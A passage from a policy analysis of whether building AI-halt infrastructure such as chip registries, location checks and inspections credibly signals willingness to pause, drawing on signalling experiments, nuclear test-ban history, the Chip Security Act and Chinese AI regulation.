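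Some supporters of a halt argue that pausing now is simpler than promising to pause later. A later halt requires governments to recognise the right moment and act together under great pressure, when the breakout time may be short. The loss from being cheated, D, may also have grown by then. If D tripled to 48 while the tools were being built, a state with a C of 2 and a p of 0.2 would face a total of 11.6, barely below the 12 it faced before it had any tools. It would halt only if the value of a halt had also risen, perhaps because the dangers had become more obvious.

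Waiting therefore has a downside that supporters of preparation can easily overlook. But an immediate halt must pass the same test, and with the original numbers the state would refuse it. There may be no political will for a full halt, and some people think further experience with advanced systems still helps researchers make them safer.

The two countries might agree to a narrower pause today. Suppose they stopped only their largest training runs, and V was 5, C was 1 and D was 6. Even with a p of 0.5, the total would be 4 and both would agree. Inspectors could check such a pause partly by looking at large data centres to confirm that they lacked the fast cabling these runs need. Companies could still improve their methods through smaller experiments, so the pause would gradually lose its effect. But it would give both governments time to build better tools and, unlike building the tools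 alone, would require each of them to give something up.

### Halts that are easy to end

A halt that is easy to start may also be easy to end. The office that refuses licences can start granting them again, and data centres that are switched off but intact can soon restart. Easy enforcement makes a government more willing to begin a halt, but does not by itself penalise a government that abandons it.

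The ability to restart also helps to keep a halt in place, because a state that expects its rival to resume development has less to gain from cheating. In Gan's model, the threat to restart is believable only if restarting would recover enough of the victim's position to justify the extra cost and danger. That condition holds in the main example, but a great fear of AI, which gives governments a reason to halt, can also make the threat less believable. When Gan assumed that a race would carry an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, the leader preferred to stay paused even after catching the follower cheating, so no amount of monitoring would have deterred cheating at the beginning. The threat became believable only after 6.1 months of safety research had made a race less dangerous, and cooperation was then possible only until month 10.4.

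Existing treaties offer little guidance on how a halt should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty, and most of their exit rules concerned a single country leaving. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. Countries could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

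Finke based the four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. But a member that withdraws may already have thousands of idle chips and could restart them within days. The notice period would protect its rivals only if something such as on-site inspectors, or locks the country could not remove by itself, kept those chips off until the period ended. Finke also warns that companies expecting a fixed-term agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand.

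Governments could make a restart deliberately slow, for example by dismantling the connections between chips. This would discourage a country from leaving the pause on impulse, but would also delay an honest country's response to cheating. In Gan's main example, cooperation would be possible only until month 14.8, rather than 18.9, if a government needed one month to restart, and only until month 10.9 if it needed two.

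## How rivals have read costly preparations

The models described so far assume that a rival works out which type of state would send a costly signal and revises its estimate of the sender accordingly. Political scientists have tested this assumption with games, surveys and records of past crises. Nearly all of their evidence concerns threats of war, and none of it concerns AI. The history of nuclear testing is closer to an AI halt, because scientists and governments developed ways to verify a test ban before one was in force.

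### Senders expect more credit than they get

*Are Costly Signals More Credible* (Quek 2016) reports three controlled experiments on sunk costs. One player, the sender, could make a threat with or without paying a cost, and the other, the receiver, decided whether to give way. Quek randomly assigned some senders high resolve, meaning a greater willingness to fight. Much as the theory predicts, these senders were more likely to pay, but receivers were just as likely to give way when the sender had paid nothing.

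Quek later reported that free threats deterred 51 per cent of receivers in an online version of the game and 56 per cent in a laboratory version with participants from MIT. That seems to be more than theory predicts. A costly threat cost the sender 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and in theory only resolved senders would pay it, so receivers should have taken a free threat as a bluff.

A government that builds a registry to reassure a rival could be disappointed in the same way. Its officials know how much money and political effort the registry took, and may assume the rival gives them credit for it.

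The cost in these games may have been too low to impress anyone. Quek's 2017 survey of American adults, described earlier, tested this by including both low-cost and high-cost signals. Each participant read about one kind of cost at one level, so about 140 people judged each version. They rated how likely the threat was to be carried out, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | Free signal | Cheap signal (2 out of 10) | Expensive signal (10 out of 10) | Rise from free to expensive |
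|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35, not statistically significant |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 |

The rows are hard to compare with each other. Scores for the four free signals range from 3.11 to 4.45, presumably because Quek had to word each scenario differently. That 1.34-point gap is larger than the effect of an expensive signal in every row but the last. Comparisons within a row are safer because only the size of the cost changes.

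Quek concludes that every mechanism can improve credibility when the costs are high, but the evidence for installment costs is weak. The expensive signal beat the cheap one by half a point, which was just statistically significant. The gap between the expensive signal and the free one was not significant, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15 per cent of the time.

This is the most discouraging result for halt infrastructure, since registry staff, landmark servers and inspections are mainly running costs. Quek suggests that receivers may discount such costs because people care less about future payments. Survey participants were also told that the country would pay, whereas a new government could close an inspection agency, which might make the agency even less convincing.

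Low-cost signals scored slightly lower than cost-free ones for every mechanism except reducible costs. None of these drops was statistically significant, and Quek leaves open whether they were a coincidence. The drops would fit Fearon's argument that a half-hearted commitment marks its sender as weak. A rival would probably see halt infrastructure as a low-cost signal too.

### Leaders read the same signal differently

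Students and online volunteers might read signals differently from politicians, so *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) used a survey experiment with decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved these leaders thought a state was, and the public also responded to both. This makes it harder to dismiss Quek's surveys for using ordinary adults as participants.

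However, the Israeli leaders differed widely on how credible the signals were. The differences followed their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. If the same is true of promises, an inspection programme might reassure one foreign minister but not the next, even if both understood the technology equally well. A change of government in the rival state could then undo the effect of a signal, even if the builder had changed nothing.

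The Israeli study measured opinions about a state's resolve, while Quek's games measured decisions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A state's registry could raise a rival's confidence in its sincerity from 30 per cent to 45, but the rival would still refuse to slow down if it needed 60. The builder needs the rival to act differently, so a small improvement in the rival's opinion may be of little use.

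### Promises that take effort

*Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) studied promises rather than threats, and tested whether people trust a promise more when it took the sender more effort to make. Recipients did trust higher-effort promises more often, but the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, recipients did not expect higher-effort promises to be more reliable either.

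The recipients apparently responded to the effort even though they did not regard it as evidence of honesty. They may have felt that someone who had taken trouble deserved some trust in return, though the result does not show why. This might encourage a government that builds halt infrastructure, but its rival should be more worried, because the costlier promises gained extra trust without being any more honest, so that trust was probably misplaced.

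A foreign ministry is likely to interpret a rival's preparations less generously than a participant in an experiment would, because it employs analysts to look for deception and would lose far more by being wrong.

The evidence from threats also has to be applied to promises with care, because the receiver faces different risks. A state that wrongly ignores a threat may end up in a war, so it has reason to take even a doubtful threat seriously. If it wrongly ignores a promise to pause, it misses a chance to cooperate but can continue its own AI programme, whereas if it wrongly believes the promise, it slows down alone. An increase in credibility that makes a rival give way to a threat might therefore not be enough to make it join a halt. The exception would be a rival already very afraid of the race itself, since continuing would seem dangerous too.

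The findings on how people discount future payments and how much leaders differ are more likely to apply to promises, since they do not obviously depend on what the sender promises to do. But none of these studies tested them on restraint between states.

### Treaties, bases and shows of force

Records of real disputes avoid the artificiality of experiments, but they make cause and effect harder to establish. *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) used data from 1950 to 2000 to study what deters attacks on the allies of nuclear powers. A public alliance treaty ties hands, while stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's soil combines sunk and installment costs. The study found that having a nuclear-armed ally significantly deterred attacks, but stationing the weapons in the protected country added no further deterrence.

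The two researchers identified 23 foreign deployments of nuclear weapons from declassified documents and other sources. In a shorter account of the work, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), they explain that many host countries were never attacked, but neither were many countries without such weapons, and the difference between the two groups was statistically negligible. They conclude that public commitments did at least as well as the expensive deployments.

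One possible explanation is that nuclear powers sent weapons to the allies they thought were in most danger, such as West Germany during the Cold War. If those countries would otherwise have suffered more attacks, the weapons may have helped without making them safer than average. A treaty may also have already deterred most of the attacks that could be deterred, leaving little for the weapons to add.

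For a halt, the study suggests that a public treaty might do more to convince a rival than a large programme of inspectors and registries. But the comparison is limited. An American promise to defend West Germany was believable partly because the United States already had the forces to do it, and a government that could not find its own country's chips would have no such capability behind a promise to halt AI. The weapons abroad were also, in Quek's phrase, "militarily superfluous", whereas a halt would need at least some of its infrastructure to work.

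*Strength in Signals* (Post 2014), a master's thesis at the University of Virginia, reached a similar result for shows of force. Post separated demonstrations by land, sea and air forces, and compared how often states gave in to the threats that accompanied them. Spending more on the demonstration made no difference to whether the target complied, but the target was more likely to comply if the demonstration also tied the sender's hands.

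The two sets of records give less support to sunk-cost signals than the surveys do. Survey participants know only what the researcher tells them, so a costly signal stands out. A government in a real crisis has often watched its opponent for years and may learn little from one more costly action. States also choose when to send costly signals. If they save them for opponents who are unlikely to back down, the signals will look less effective than they are.

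Preparations can occasionally convince a rival more than their cost would suggest. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba. According to Soviet sources that Quek cites, this did not immediately persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to back down. Kennedy also evacuated the families of American personnel from the US base at Guantánamo. A few days later, Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received the report shortly before he wrote his letter of 26 October proposing a peaceful settlement.

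Preparing hospitals, like building bomb shelters, made sense mainly for a government that seriously expected to fight. The Soviet Union also learned of the order from its own spies, whose reports may have been more convincing than an American announcement. The nearest equivalent for a halt would be the teams trained to confirm that data centres have stayed switched off.

But the hospital order was only one of several warnings. On the same day, Khrushchev learned that the United States had raised its nuclear forces to their second-highest level of alert, and that an American journalist had told Soviet agents an invasion was close. Any of these might have influenced him, and the hospital report alone might not have been enough.

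### Seismic stations near the Soviet test site

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the earth, so a country can monitor a test ban with seismometers. Small explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes at long range, but for decades Soviet leaders resisted foreign monitors on their territory because they saw them as a cover for spying.

In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration continued testing. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up monitoring stations near each country's main test site. By July, American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. Private donors paid for the American work.

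By admitting the scientists, the Soviet government gave up secrecy around a military site, which it had long valued. Doing so would have been harder for a government that planned to test in secret, so the stations were a better signal than their equipment budget would suggest. But the Soviet Union was not conducting nuclear tests when the stations opened, and after it resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during tests. The stations were therefore evidence that Soviet leaders could accept monitoring during a pause, but much weaker evidence that they would accept it when they had something to hide.

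American politicians disagreed about what the Soviet pause in nuclear testing meant. The White House did not join it, and officials there argued that pausing was easy for the Soviet Union because it had just completed a busy series of tests. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to withhold money for most American tests, on condition that the Soviet Union also limited its tests and accepted monitoring. House leaders dropped the measure in October, shortly before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik.

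The vote is weak evidence that the stations changed anyone's mind. In February, before the stations existed, the House had already passed a resolution in favour of a test ban. Any change in American opinion could also have come from the Soviet Union's pause in nuclear testing, which lasted about 18 months. In Kydd's model, the pause was the cooperative act that carried a risk, and the stations let outsiders confirm part of it.

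### The joint experiments of 1988

By 1988 the two governments were working together on the narrower problem of how to measure the size of underground nuclear tests. In 1974 they had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited these tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it. American officials suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. They wanted to measure explosions by burying a cable close to the bomb and recording how quickly the shock wave crushed the cable. Soviet officials preferred seismometers, which could measure explosions from much farther away.

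The governments agreed to try both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each side had to let the other's specialists and equipment into one of its most secret sites.

The two countries signed new verification rules in June 1990. The US Senate approved the treaty that September with no votes against it, and it came into force in December, 16 years after it was signed. American officials had evidently concluded that they could measure Soviet tests well enough to accept the treaty.

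But the trial answered a technical question, and the politics had also changed. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in December 1987 to scrap their medium-range missiles, with inspectors on each other's territory, and by 1990 the Cold War was ending. A limit of 150 kilotons also let both countries continue testing, and it is easier to trust a rival to observe a limit that restricts it only slightly.

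Even so, the experiment has two features that a national chip registry lacks. Both countries took part, so neither had to go first alone, and each used its own instruments on the other's territory instead of relying on the host's reports. In a comparable AI experiment, American inspectors would measure a training run in a Chinese data centre and Chinese inspectors would measure one in the United States. This could help settle whether the checks work, but the two governments would still need other evidence to learn whether either country would stop training when asked.

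### A monitoring system for a treaty not in force

The International Monitoring System, the network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, is the largest example of building before an agreement takes effect. Countries began signing the treaty in September 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. At the end of 2025, nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, had not ratified it or had withdrawn their ratification.

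The signatories built the network anyway. They planned 337 stations and laboratories worldwide to detect vibrations in the ground, sea and air and to sample the air for radioactive particles. About 300 were operating by 2025. The network cost roughly $1 billion to build, and the organisation that runs it has a budget of about $130 million a year. It has succeeded as a means of detection, picking up all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

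The monitoring network for the nuclear test-ban treaty has been less successful at making governments more willing to commit. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, most of the network did not yet exist, and many opponents argued that nobody could reliably detect small secret tests. The network's completion answered much of that objection, but more than 25 years after the vote the Senate had not voted again. Either the objection was never the main obstacle, or other obstacles had replaced it.

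The United States has paid more than a fifth of the organisation's budget but has not ratified the treaty in a quarter of a century, so a rival would have been wrong to take the payments as a sign that it was willing to ratify. American officials had other reasons to pay, since the data help them watch North Korea and other countries whether or not the treaty enters into force. In 2001 the Bush administration stopped supporting preparations for on-site inspections, which the organisation can carry out only once the treaty is in force, but continued to fund the monitoring stations. That choice was better evidence of the administration's attitude to the treaty than the total amount it paid.

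Host countries can interrupt monitoring for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In August 2019 an explosion during a Russian weapons test near the White Sea released radiation, and several Russian stations that sample the air soon stopped sending data. Russian officials said that sharing the data was voluntary, which is true until the treaty enters into force. A chip registry or a set of servers for verifying chip locations, built before any halt, would have the same weakness if its owner could disconnect it when the results became embarrassing.

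Russia went further in November 2023 and withdrew its ratification of the treaty, while promising to keep its monitoring stations open. President Vladimir Putin said this matched the position of the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. Having the stations did not prevent Russia from withdrawing, and keeping them open did little to reassure governments alarmed by the withdrawal.

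Most nuclear powers have refrained from test explosions since the 1990s. The network probably helps, because a state that tests can expect the world to find out. But the established nuclear powers also have data from earlier tests, can study their weapons with computers and laboratory experiments, and would attract heavy criticism if they resumed testing. Some might have held back without the network, so it is unclear from their restraint how much the network contributed.

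### Keeping the test sites ready

The governments that paid for monitoring also paid to stay ready to resume nuclear testing. The United States came to want this ability in 1961, when the Soviet Union ended an informal pause in testing that the two countries and Britain had observed since late 1958. The Soviet series began on 1 September and included dozens of explosions, one of them the largest ever. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks, but did not begin a new atmospheric series until the following April. American military chiefs later made readiness to resume testing a condition of their support for the partial test ban of 1963.

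President Clinton adopted a similar condition in 1995, when he was seeking a complete ban on nuclear tests. His administration had already set a target of being able to test within two to three years of a decision to do so. The next administration wanted to cut that period to 18 months, and asked Congress for about $25 million towards this for 2004. The American share of the monitoring organisation's budget has recently been around $30 million a year. A rival could not have told from these two sums whether the United States was preparing to comply with a ban or to abandon it.

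A country can stay ready to test nuclear weapons and still sincerely wish not to. Readiness protects it if its rival cheats, and Clinton's condition helped reassure American officials who would otherwise have opposed the treaty. But a government that planned to break out of a ban would also keep its test site ready. The preparations therefore don't help a rival tell the two kinds of government apart, just as a registry doesn't when both kinds have a use for it.

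Rivals tend to read costly preparations as threatening. In 2020 the US State Department raised concerns that China might be conducting very small nuclear tests, citing digging at the Lop Nur test site and signs that China was preparing to use the site all year. China also hosts stations in the international monitoring network, but these did not settle the matter, and an interruption in their data became another reason for suspicion. The State Department complained that China had interrupted the data. The monitoring organisation said the interruption was connected with contract arrangements and that data had been flowing since the previous August.

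A monitoring network reassures rivals gradually, through years of uninterrupted data, while an order to prepare a test site can alarm them immediately. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later his energy secretary said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. On 5 November Putin nevertheless told officials to draft proposals for possible preparations to resume Russian testing.

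## Other uses of the same tools, and what they do to the signal

The monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban were useful to the United States even without the treaty, and halt infrastructure has many more such uses. *Repurposing* it for other ends, such as export enforcement, surveillance or coercion, weakens the signal. It lowers the net cost, because benefits that arrive without a pause offset part of the spending. It also gives the rival another explanation for why the infrastructure was built.

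Even when the net cost looks high, a rival may attribute the spending to something other than readiness for a pause. Suppose a government spends $500 million on chip tracking that prevents only $100 million worth of smuggling. The net cost appears to be $400 million, but a rival could attribute the whole sum to legislators who wanted to look tough before an election.

An invented example shows how much this matters. As in the earlier game, the rival starts out 30 per cent confident that it faces a pausing state and slows down only if its confidence reaches 60 per cent. Suppose nine in ten pausing states would build a registry but only one in ten racing states would, because racing states have no use for it. Seeing a registry then makes the rival 79 per cent confident. If smuggling gives eight in ten racing states a reason to build one too, its confidence rises only to 33 per cent. If the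 registry is more useful for racing than for pausing, so that eight in ten racing states build it but only six in ten pausing states do, its confidence falls to 24 per cent.

### The Chip Security Act

The clearest American case is the Chip Security Act, a bill to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to China. The United States has restricted exports of these chips since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers got more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

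The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, is a detailed version of the bill. It would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The department could accept periodic audits at the buyer's site, or periodic statements that no chips are missing from a trusted company, usually an American one that controls them. It could also require location checks with landmark servers, or any other method that reliably showed the chips had not been diverted. The rules could differ between regions and between companies.

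| Step | Deadline after the bill becomes law | Date if that happens in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to use | 210 days | July 2027 |
| It proposes regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | One year | December 2027 |
| It reports on stronger mechanisms | Two years | December 2028 |
| It may require the stronger mechanisms | Up to two years after that | December 2030 |

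*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the bill of May 2025 with the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. The main deadline had doubled from about six months to a year, and the department no longer had to impose the stronger mechanisms even if it thought them appropriate. Rehman suspects pressure from the chip industry, and also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which could give an owner time to move chips before the auditors arrive. By June the wording was softer still, and a rule requiring companies to report failed checks had become optional.

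The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, publicly called the tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. NVIDIA seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said the company's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, so the only evidence is Foster's word, and he wants the bill to pass. But his account fits with NVIDIA's work on its own location software.

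The bill was not yet law on 9 December 2026. It was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The same package included two other export measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as NVIDIA's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would push American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Support for all three had grown after legislators questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China.

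### What the bill tells Beijing

A government that wants to keep chips from China would probably gain more than it loses from the Chip Security Act. Enforcement would improve at little expense, and trade might grow too. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries among the possible benefits. CBO expects the department to refuse more export licences, but the buyers and sellers would bear that loss.

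Chinese officials can also find another explanation in American politicians' public statements. Brian Mast, who chairs the committee that approved the bill, said "This is about winning the AI Arms Race" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Huizenga's version would also require the Pentagon to report every year on how China's missile force uses AI and exploits American chips. Even specialists with no part in the politics discuss the technology this way. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses location checks as a means of enforcing export controls.

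A government preparing to stop its own AI companies would probably begin with the chips in its own data centres, but Huizenga's version exempts every chip inside the United States. The department may keep a record of each exported chip's location and user but does not have to. The text does not direct it to require a kill switch, a lock that works only in certain places, or physical changes to chips for location checks.

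Those last clauses protect NVIDIA's customers less than they might appear to, because they limit only what the bill requires the department to do. They don't forbid the department from demanding a kill switch under some other power. That may be enough protection for an American company, but it might not be for a Chinese one.

### How China has responded

Chinese officials objected to chip tracking before any American rule required it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain suspected "back doors" in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The Chip Security Act had been introduced less than three months earlier and was far from passing, but the regulator cited American legislators' calls for tracking functions in advanced chips. It also cited American experts who had said that NVIDIA's technology for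 locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors. In the following weeks Chinese authorities reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

Beijing criticised the bill again in July 2026, when legislators moved to add it and the two other export measures to the defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called the move a new escalation in the technology rivalry between the two countries.

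In November the Commerce Department went further with its own rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

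Parts of the November rule would be useful in a halt. It requires data centres to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers. It also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, so companies will have to distinguish that kind of computing from the training of advanced models. But the rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models, and it puts no limit on American companies. The United States is therefore, from Beijing's point of view, already trying to impose a halt on China alone.

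Chinese officials' public statements may not reflect what they believe. The officials would criticise export controls whatever they thought of American intentions, and alarm about back doors helps Huawei sell chips. Still, both ministries described the November rule as an attempt to hold China back, and neither suggested it was groundwork for mutual restraint.

### How Washington might read China's rules

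China has registries too, though mostly of algorithms and services. Since 2022 companies have had to file details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Since August 2023 they have also had to pass a security assessment and file the model with the regulator before offering the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. By the end of 2024, 302 services had done so.

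The assessment largely tests models' outputs. Under a 2024 technical standard, reviewers ask a model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The 2023 rules also require content to uphold "core socialist values". They do not cover research that a company does not release to the Chinese public, so a developer could train a dangerous model in private without filing anything.

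China's nearest counterpart to a compute registry is a plan its industry ministry published in May 2025. It would give the country's computing centres common identifiers and connect them so that users could find spare capacity. Officials could later use the identifiers to find chips they wanted to stop, but the current aim is to get more computing done.

The activities Beijing has already stopped are better evidence that it could enforce a halt. In 2021 it banned Bitcoin mining, which, like AI, runs on specialised chips that use a great deal of electricity. University of Cambridge researchers had estimated that China did about three-quarters of the world's mining in September 2019. The share they could observe fell to zero in July and August 2021 but was back above a fifth by September, apparently because many miners had continued in secret. On a much smaller scale, several Chinese AI companies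 switched off picture recognition in their chatbots during the June 2025 university entrance exams to prevent cheating.

An American official could reasonably conclude from this evidence that the Chinese government firmly controls its companies and could close large data centres quickly, though small ones might escape. The evidence doesn't show that China would honour a mutual halt. The filing system helps the Communist Party control what people read, so China would want it just as much if it planned to race as if it planned to pause. That benefit also keeps the system's net cost to Beijing low.

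Some American observers think the Chinese rules are useful for more than censorship. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that officials can reuse the algorithm registry for later rules with other aims. His point is about what officials are able to do, and it applies equally to American export records.

### Switching off another country's chips

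A government could use a hardware lock on exported chips to threaten the countries that bought them. A lock meant to stop thieves is technically much the same as one meant to coerce customers. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya, where they found that someone had locked it remotely. Paying owners of the same models could have wondered who else was able to lock their machines.

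Allies also worry about this. In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine, European politicians asked whether it could disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to their countries. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that the aircraft had no kill switch. The discussion continued because the buyers still depended on the United States for software and spare parts.

The power to threaten others can also offset the cost of building the tools. In the earlier example, locks on chips at home cost $100 million and brought no benefit without a pause. If the government put the locks on exported chips instead, and valued the power to threaten foreign buyers at $150 million, it would come out $50 million ahead without any pause. The rival would then be right to see the locks as a weapon.

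### Targets and takeovers

A registry of every data centre could also be used to choose targets for an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a world in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, first with cyberattacks and in the extreme case by striking data centres. A rival's registry would be very helpful to a government considering such a strike. The largest sites are visible from space anyway, so the registry would mainly reveal the smaller ones and show which buildings held the best chips.

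Enemy states have exchanged lists of this kind. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, including after their military clash in May 2025. But these lists accompany a promise not to attack, and each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list.

A government could also use a compute registry to seize chips. Before the First World War, the British Army counted the country's horses, and in August 1914 it requisitioned well over 100,000 within about two weeks. If ten companies each owned a million suitable chips, a government that seized them all could in principle devote ten million to a single national project.

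This use appeals especially to a state racing to build advanced AI. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental work. Congress has not set one up, but a Chinese analyst who saw the United States counting its domestic chips would have to consider whether it was preparing to switch them off or to pool them. The analyst might not be able to tell from the legal powers involved, because Scher and colleagues suggest using the power to buy private property for public use to carry out a halt, and the same power would work for a takeover.

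### Surveillance at home

Some of the tools for halting AI would let officials see who is using computing power and for what purpose. A record of chip owners reveals fairly little about private life. Checks on cloud customers reveal more, and snapshots of a chip's memory could reveal almost anything that passed through it, including private messages and medical records.

The United States has tried to build government access into hardware before. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls while government agencies kept copies of the keys. Privacy groups and technology companies opposed it. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. Few people bought the device, and foreign customers had reason to avoid it because the U.S. government could decrypt their calls.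 The government abandoned it within a few years.

Surveillance affects the signal differently in different countries. An authoritarian government gains from watching its citizens, so building the tools is less of a sacrifice and weaker evidence that it is willing to pause. In a democracy, ministers may lose votes over the same tools, but voters who dislike being monitored will probably dislike it just as much whether the government means to pause or to race, so the lost votes don't show which it intends.

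### Preparing to stop while trying to stay ahead

IFP combines its proposals for verification research with measures to extend the American lead in AI. The two are compatible. A country with a year's lead, unlike one with a month's lead, can slow down for six months to deal with a dangerous system and still be ahead. A longer lead may also make the country behind more willing to negotiate. If the lead shrinks anyway, the countries can still use the verification work to agree on limits.

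A government that wants to be able to slow down has good reason to extend its lead and to welcome research that might one day persuade its rival to stop. But this combination is a poor way to reassure China, because a racing state would do the same.

A longer lead can also make deception more profitable. In the earlier game, a total cost of 17 deterred a racing state that would gain 15 from being believed. If a longer lead raised that gain to 20, the racing state would build the tools anyway, and the signal would no longer separate the two types. A longer lead would not have this effect if it made an unfair advantage less valuable, for instance because the leader was already so far ahead that a rival's pause added little.

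### Telling peaceful uses from hostile ones

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe study a similar problem in arms control. They ask why countries manage to limit some technologies with both civilian and military uses but not others. They compare technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and by how deeply each technology is integrated into the armed forces and the wider economy.

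If a technology's uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to catch a violation. If the technology is also widely used, looking closely exposes many secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to be hardest when both are true. AI chips seem to meet both conditions, since the same chip can run a shop's recommendation system or train a military model, and banks, hospitals, universities and armies all use AI chips.

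Vaynman and Volpe wrote about the technologies that treaties limit, but their distinction also applies to the tools that enforce treaties. The agency that runs a chip registry and the chips it covers are better evidence of its purpose than its serial numbers, which look the same whatever the registry is for. Export officials who record only chips abroad are probably enforcing export controls, while a team trained to check idle data centres at home probably isn't.

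In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Vaynman focus on the danger that inspections reveal too much. Monitoring has to make a country transparent enough for others to trust that it is complying, but not so transparent that they can use what they learn to attack it. Suppose inspectors would have to see 60 per cent of a country's data centres to catch cheating, but the country believes that showing them more than 40 per cent would expose it to sabotage. No amount of inspection would then satisfy both sides, even if both sincerely wanted the agreement.

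Iraq in the 1990s is one of their cases. Saddam Hussein's government feared that United Nations weapons inspectors would help its enemies find and kill its leaders. According to American press reports in 1999, US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services, and American and British air strikes in December 1998 hit some of those services. Iraq had by then destroyed most of its banned weapons, but its obstruction of the inspectors convinced many foreign officials that it was still hiding them.

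The same could happen with data centres. If a country refused to admit chip inspectors, its rivals might conclude that it planned to cheat, when it was afraid of being spied on or bombed. Offering to send inspectors is also much weaker evidence of good faith than agreeing to receive them, because inspections give the sender intelligence about the host.

### The tools would still exist

Supporters of early building can reply that motives matter less than results. A chip registry built to catch smugglers would still be there if governments later wanted a halt. Rehman, who supports a treaty to pause AI, wants the Commerce Department to be required to record the location and user of every exported chip, partly because the records could help verify a treaty later.

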